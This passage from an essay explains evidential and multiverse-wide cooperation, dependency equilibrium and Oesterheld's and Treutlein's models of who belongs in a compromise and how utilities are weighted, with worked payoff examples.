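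The wording also matters, because a participant may think that the uneven proposal does more good and still call the even one a better compromise. The answers are therefore more useful to an adviser who needs a proposal that people will accept than to a moral judge. Philosophers who treat intuitions as evidence can still give the answers some moral weight, though the study covered only American adults.

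The rules may also disagree less often in practice than the experiment suggests. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing data, the rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 comparisons based on a survey about whom self-driving cars should save. These rates depend on how one turns the data into utilities. Like the experiment, these analyses took the list of affected groups as given, so the rates leave out any disagreement about whom to include.

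## Cooperating with agents one never meets

In evidential cooperation, an agent cooperates because its own choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will choose likewise. The agents never communicate, and each may not know how many others there are or what they value. Unlike people who bargain, or experimenters who study them, an agent therefore can't list everyone affected and ask what they want. Each agent has to decide alone who belongs in the compromise and how much each participant's utility counts, and the result is good only if the others decide in much the same way.

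### Playing against a copy

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where a prisoner who cooperates loses 1 and the other gains 2, two identical programs will cooperate if each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality in 1983. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a game of Hofstadter's in which 20 people who think alike each reply to a letter with C or D. Sending C gives each of the other 19 people \$2, and sending D gives the sender \$5. Each person therefore gets \$5 more by sending D than by sending C, whatever the others do. But everyone gets \$38 if all send C, and only \$5 if all send D.

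The players need not be exact copies. If Prisoner 2's choice matches Prisoner 1's with probability *m*, Prisoner 1 expects a payoff of 2*m* − 1 from cooperating and 2(1 − *m*) from defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when *m* is above 3/4.

Information about the others can remove the reason to cooperate. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will send D. The player's own reply then provides hardly any further evidence about theirs, so D is better. If the postal worker tells everyone, most people defect, and they all end up poorer than if they had not been told.

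Many philosophers reject this kind of reasoning because they think a choice should be judged only by what it causes. Oesterheld cites a survey about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put money in one box only if it predicted that the player would leave a second box behind. About 30% of the philosophers favoured taking both boxes, as causal reasoning recommends, and 20% favoured taking one. Someone who considers only effects can still have a reason to commit to cooperation before being copied, since the commitment causes the copies to cooperate, but this reason doesn't apply to agents who already exist far away.

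### Strangers in a large universe

People on Earth usually know too much about each other, and are too different, for superrationality to matter much. Oesterheld argues that it matters more if the universe is vast, or if there are many universes, because some distant agents then probably reason about such problems the way we do.

Suppose someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering is left. This person can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or build a society rich in art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Somewhere else, a lover of art lives among plenty of art and much suffering that would be easy to relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help the other's cause is evidence that the other does the same.

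Oesterheld considers a simple case in which a large number of agents always choose alike. Each can either produce a benefit *b* for its own values or give a benefit *B* to a random participant. If they all give, each expects to receive *B*, so giving is better whenever *B* is larger than *b*, and an agent's own values get no priority.

Real correlations would be much weaker, but the number of agents could make up for that. If one agent's cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, the agent can expect 10 million more cooperators. It doesn't matter that countless other agents take the benefits and give nothing, as long as they would do so whether or not it cooperates.

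This reply works only if the correlated agents include some with different values. If an agent's choice is evidence only about near-copies of itself, those copies already want what it wants, so there is nothing to trade. Oesterheld answers that the same decision method can serve almost any goal, and that people who agree about decision theory often disagree about ethics. These points make correlation between agents with different values plausible, but we can't estimate its strength from them.

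The correlation could also be negative, so that cooperating is evidence that others defect. Oesterheld thinks this unlikely, because learning that one agent cooperates would normally make us expect more cooperation from others. A group can also contain only so much negative correlation. Any number of agents can all act alike, but if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always act alike.

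### Who belongs in the compromise

In ordinary cooperation we help those who can help us back. Oesterheld drops this requirement and illustrates why with a long line of people who can each give \$5 to the next person or keep \$2. Nobody can repay the person before them. But someone who doesn't know their position and thinks like the others should give, because if they give, the person before them probably does too.

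If everyone knows their position, cooperation can unravel. The first person has nobody to receive from and keeps the \$2. The second foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line. Oesterheld proposes settling on a policy before learning one's position, or choosing the policy one would have settled on before learning it, as in updateless decision theory.

An agent can therefore be on the list without having any power over the others. A strong civilization has reason to spare a weak one that reasons as it does, because a stronger civilization may have the same power over it. The stratified test for cooperative oracles does almost the opposite, ignoring the preferences of anyone on whom nobody depends. Ann's dog, Rosko, is not on the list because he doesn't reason about such choices, but he counts indirectly if participants care about animals.

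Oesterheld thinks the only agents we can safely exclude are those who don't cooperate in this way themselves. That rule makes no cooperator worse off. An agent that looks for a narrower rule, such as helping only those who can return the favour, has evidence that others are looking for rules that would exclude it.

Being similar isn't enough, however. A participant must also meet five conditions:

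1. It cares about the state of the world, and not only about its own actions or experiences.
2. It cares about places where other participants live.
3. Others can find out enough about what it values.
4. Others can do something to promote those values.
5. Everyone gains from the compromise.

The prisoners' jailer fails the last condition even if all three reason alike, because no outcome leaves all three better off. The jailer is clearly the one to leave out, since only the two prisoners have anything to gain from each other. With millions of partly conflicting value systems, many different groups of them might meet the condition.

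### Weights without negotiation

Oesterheld argues that all participants should maximize the same impartially weighted sum of utilities, because they would waste gains from trade if each favoured its own values. This was later proved for a class of cases in the theorem on common weights described above.

To make the weights impartial, Oesterheld proposes that everyone should gain equally from the compromise. This again requires a way to compare gains. It also leaves open whether a value system with many adherents or large resources should gain more than one with few. If it should not gain more, an agent who knows that others already represent its values has little reason to join.

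Sometimes no choice of weights guarantees that everyone benefits. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three people own vanilla and strawberry cakes and like the flavours to different degrees. Maximizing a weighted sum gives all of each flavour to the person whose weighted value for it is highest. With two flavours and three people, someone gets nothing unless there is a tie, although other divisions would benefit all three. Ann and Bo's straight frontier has the same problem.

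It also matters when the weights are chosen. Suppose two people will each control part of a distant cake machine, and each can send one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other. One values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla cake at 1, and the other has the reverse preferences. Before they know which flavour the machine makes, equal weights are the obvious choice, and they send all the cake to whoever likes it more. If both flavours are equally likely, each expects 2.2 from this policy, against 1.5 from keeping their own cake. But if they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing under equal weights and wants different ones. Both expect to do better if they fix the weights before learning the flavour and keep to them afterwards.

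### When mutual cooperation is an equilibrium

Nash equilibrium can't represent this reasoning, because each player's choice is evaluated with the others' choices held fixed. Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It starts with a joint probability distribution over all the players' choices, in which the choices may depend on one another. The expected utility of each choice is calculated conditional on the player making it. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every choice with positive probability has the highest expected utility available to that player.

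Suppose the two prisoners both cooperate with probability 1 − *ε* and both defect with probability *ε*. Each can then be sure that the other makes the same choice, so each expects a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. We need the small probability of defection because we can't calculate the expected payoff of a choice that has probability zero. Cooperating is better for every *ε* above zero, and mutual cooperation becomes certain as *ε* shrinks to zero, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves this for every two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and shows that infinitely many dependency equilibria are better for both players than mutual defection.

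Dependency equilibrium allows cooperation but excludes very little. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection qualifies. Treutlein, extending a result of Spohn's, proves that an outcome also qualifies if it is at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution therefore qualifies if the parties' fallback is a Nash equilibrium, but so do many alternatives to it.

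Ann and Bo are no better off than before. Matching on X qualifies, and so does matching on Y. A mismatch in which Ann is sure to pick X and Bo is sure to pick Y also qualifies if each thinks that switching would be evidence that the other had switched too. Each then expects switching to lead to another mismatch, so neither expects to gain by it.

This could be the right belief for two similar minds, though it may sound perverse. Ann and Bo coordinate if Ann's choice of X is evidence that Bo also picks X, but not if it is evidence that Bo, like Ann, picks the convention that suits him. "Choosing alike" has a clear meaning when two programs are in identical positions, but here its meaning depends on how we describe Ann's choice.

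### Belief as a weight

Participants in a large universe don't know who else is out there. Treutlein models this with a large number *n* of agents, each in a separate universe, and a set of types. A type is a combination of values and opportunities. Each agent knows its own type, *t*, and assigns probability *p*(*t′* | *t*) to any other agent being of type *t′*.

The model assumes that utilities are additively separable, so that each agent's contribution can be counted on its own. Let *u*(*t′*, *t*) be the utility that an agent of type *t′* provides for one of type *t* under some plan. The expected utility of the plan for type *t* is then

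EU(*t*) = *u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′* | *t*) · *u*(*t′*, *t*),

where the sum covers all types, including *t* itself. The first term is what the agent does for itself. When *n* is large, it hardly matters compared with the rest.

Treutlein gives an example with two equally likely types. A cooperative act provides 2 units for each type, while a selfish act provides 3 for the agent's own type and nothing for the other. Suppose everyone makes the same choice. With one other agent, cooperating is worth 4 and acting selfishly 4.5, because cooperating gives up 1 unit for the agent's own type and the other agent may share its values anyway. With ten others, cooperating is worth 22 and acting selfishly 18.

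The formula multiplies a type's help by the probability that other agents are of that type. Help from a type that we think makes up a tenth of the universe counts for a tenth as much as if everyone were of that type. Being thought rare therefore has the same effect on a trade as having little to offer. The weight applies to what a type contributes, not to how much its welfare matters, but it affects how much each type can get from a compromise.

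A type benefits from a compromise if it expects to gain more from other types than it loses when agents of its own type compromise as well. An agent that is certain everyone shares its type has no reason to trade.

Treutlein calculates the gains for two types with equal resources that agree on the Nash solution. Each type assigns some probability, at most one half, to any other agent being of the opposite type. In one version, utility is the square root of the resources spent, and in another it is their logarithm, so the first resources matter far more than later ones. The table uses Treutlein's formulas to show how much better each type does than it would if everyone served only their own values.

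| Belief in the other type | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units of resources | Logarithm, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| **1/4** | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| **1/10** | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

The percentages depend on where we put the zero of utility, so how each column falls is more informative than its level. With square roots, the gain falls roughly in proportion to the square of the belief, a pattern Stuart Armstrong earlier called a "double decrease". When each type thinks the other is rarer, it does less for the other and also gives less weight to what the other does. At a belief of 1/10, each devotes 1.2% of its resources to the other type.

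With logarithmic utility, each agent spends 10%, which is still very useful to the recipient because a tenth of a billion units produces 89% as much utility as the whole billion. The gain then falls roughly in proportion to the belief. How much an unlikely partner matters therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish, and we would have to know this for the values of agents we have never observed.

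If one type is more common, Treutlein uses Harsanyi and Selten's rule, which weights each type in the Nash solution by its prior probability. In an example where three quarters of agents are of one type, the common type's expected utility rises from 0.75 to 0.92 and the rare type's from 0.25 to 0.39. Splitting a type into two identical ones changes nothing, because the two share its probability, so Bo would gain nothing here from a second name. However, the rule requires all participants to have the same prior, which Treutlein considers unrealistic.

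### When a subgroup does better alone

A compromise among everyone may not last if some participants can do better by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein gives a three-player example in which the first two players can help everybody, but the third can do little for the other two.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each serves only their own values** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Nash solution for all three** | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
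| **Players 1 and 2 cooperate alone** | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The Nash solution gives the most to Player 3, who contributes nothing to the other two. Those two would do better without Player 3, so the compromise is outside the core and not stable in the earlier sense. The solution in the last row is in the core.

Whether a stable outcome exists depends on what a group expects the remaining players to do if it leaves. In another of Treutlein's examples, the players get 5, 5 and 15 if each serves only their own values, because the first two players' actions also happen to benefit Player 3. If those two cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and Player 3 gets 5. Player 3 will insist on 15 if the alternative is that everyone goes back to serving their own values, and the other two will insist on 8 each. No outcome meets all these demands, so no outcome is stable.

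But if Player 3 has to expect the others to cooperate without them, Player 3 can insist on only 5, and the outcome with 8, 8 and 5 is stable. Treutlein proves that, for additively separable utilities, a stable outcome always exists if anyone who leaves must expect the rest to form whichever efficient compromises are worst for those who left. He leaves open what happens without separability, for example if some agents care about average well-being across the whole universe.

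A rule that excludes Player 3 fits badly with Oesterheld's reason for helping those who cannot repay us. Players 1 and 2 know who can help whom, like people who know their place in the line. If they had to choose a policy before learning which player they would be, each would expect 4.78 from the Nash solution but only 4.33 from the stable outcome, assuming their units are comparable. So what agents know when they choose can determine whether the less useful ones get a share.

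### What "no agreement" means

The Nash solution needs a disagreement point, which is usually the outcome if talks fail, but agents who never meet don't hold talks. Oesterheld lists several outcomes we could compare with the compromise instead: nobody compromises, one agent defects and similar agents therefore probably defect too, or everyone except one agent compromises. An agent's gain from the compromise can depend on which of these we choose, so "equal gains" may require different weights in each case.

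Treutlein's natural default is for everyone to serve only their own values. Agents would do this if their choices were independent, and it involves no threats. But in the example with 5, 5 and 15, every outcome that gives all three players at least their default payoff is unstable.

He therefore suggests setting each agent's default to what it could get alone if the others formed the efficient compromises that were worst for it. This lowers Player 3's default from 15 to 5. Every stable outcome gives each player at least its new default, which makes the new default a better starting point. Treutlein also expects it to make the bargaining solution stable, but his own first example shows that it doesn't always. In that example, the new default is still 3 for each player, so the Nash solution doesn't change and Players 1 and 2 still do better alone. We would need to change the bargaining rule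 as well as the default.

### A list with no sharp edge

Similarity comes in degrees. Oesterheld considers two agents who can each keep a benefit *b* or give the other a benefit *B*. Let *d* be how much more likely one is to give if the other gives. Each should give if

*B* > *b* / *d*.

For perfect copies, *d* is 1, and any *B* larger than *b* is enough. If each agent is 80% likely to do what the other does, *d* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and *B* must be at least 5/3 times *b*. As *d* approaches zero, the required benefit grows without limit, but no positive value of *d* excludes an agent entirely. Oesterheld wonders whether agents would form clusters, each helping mainly those most like itself.

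Treutlein treats similarity as another weight. The model assumes that each other agent either uses the same decision procedure or chooses independently. It multiplies the probability that an agent of a given type exists by the probability that such an agent uses the same procedure. If the number of agents is very large, only the relative sizes of these products matter, so general doubt about whether others reason alike makes little difference.

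Doubt about whether other agents reason as we do reduces the gain from cooperation more when it applies more strongly to agents with different values. Suppose half of all agents share our values and all of these reason as we do, but only a third of the other half do. Agents with different values then make up only a quarter of those who reason as we do. If the other type has the corresponding beliefs about us, we move from the first row of the table to the second, and under square-root returns the gain falls from 41% to 5.4% of what like-minded agents would otherwise provide. This pattern is plausible, since upbringing and evolution could shape values and habits of reasoning together.

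These calculations take the strength of the correlation as given, but nobody has a general way to measure it. Measuring it is especially hard between people, who have no source code to compare. The reasoning is also circular, because to work out what our choice is evidence for, we have to work out how a similar agent would reason about us, while that agent is trying to do the same. Treutlein concludes that forming the beliefs can't be cleanly separated from making the choice, and that the process may resemble bargaining after all. In a comment on a draft, Max Daniel connected this problem with his doubts that evidential cooperation has practical implications for humans, and thought that earlier writing had paid it too little attention.

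Treutlein replies that people have to form some beliefs about other agents even if they can't solve the problem completely. A simple rule with plausible axioms, such as the Nash solution, might serve as a focal point because similar thinkers would probably find it too. He admits that he is judging psychological plausibility here and has no equilibrium analysis to support the claim. He also mentions an argument that even a small credence in evidential reasoning may justify acting on it, since so many agents' choices are at stake. At most, this argument gives someone a reason to join a compromise, and they would still have to guess which list and which weights the others are using.
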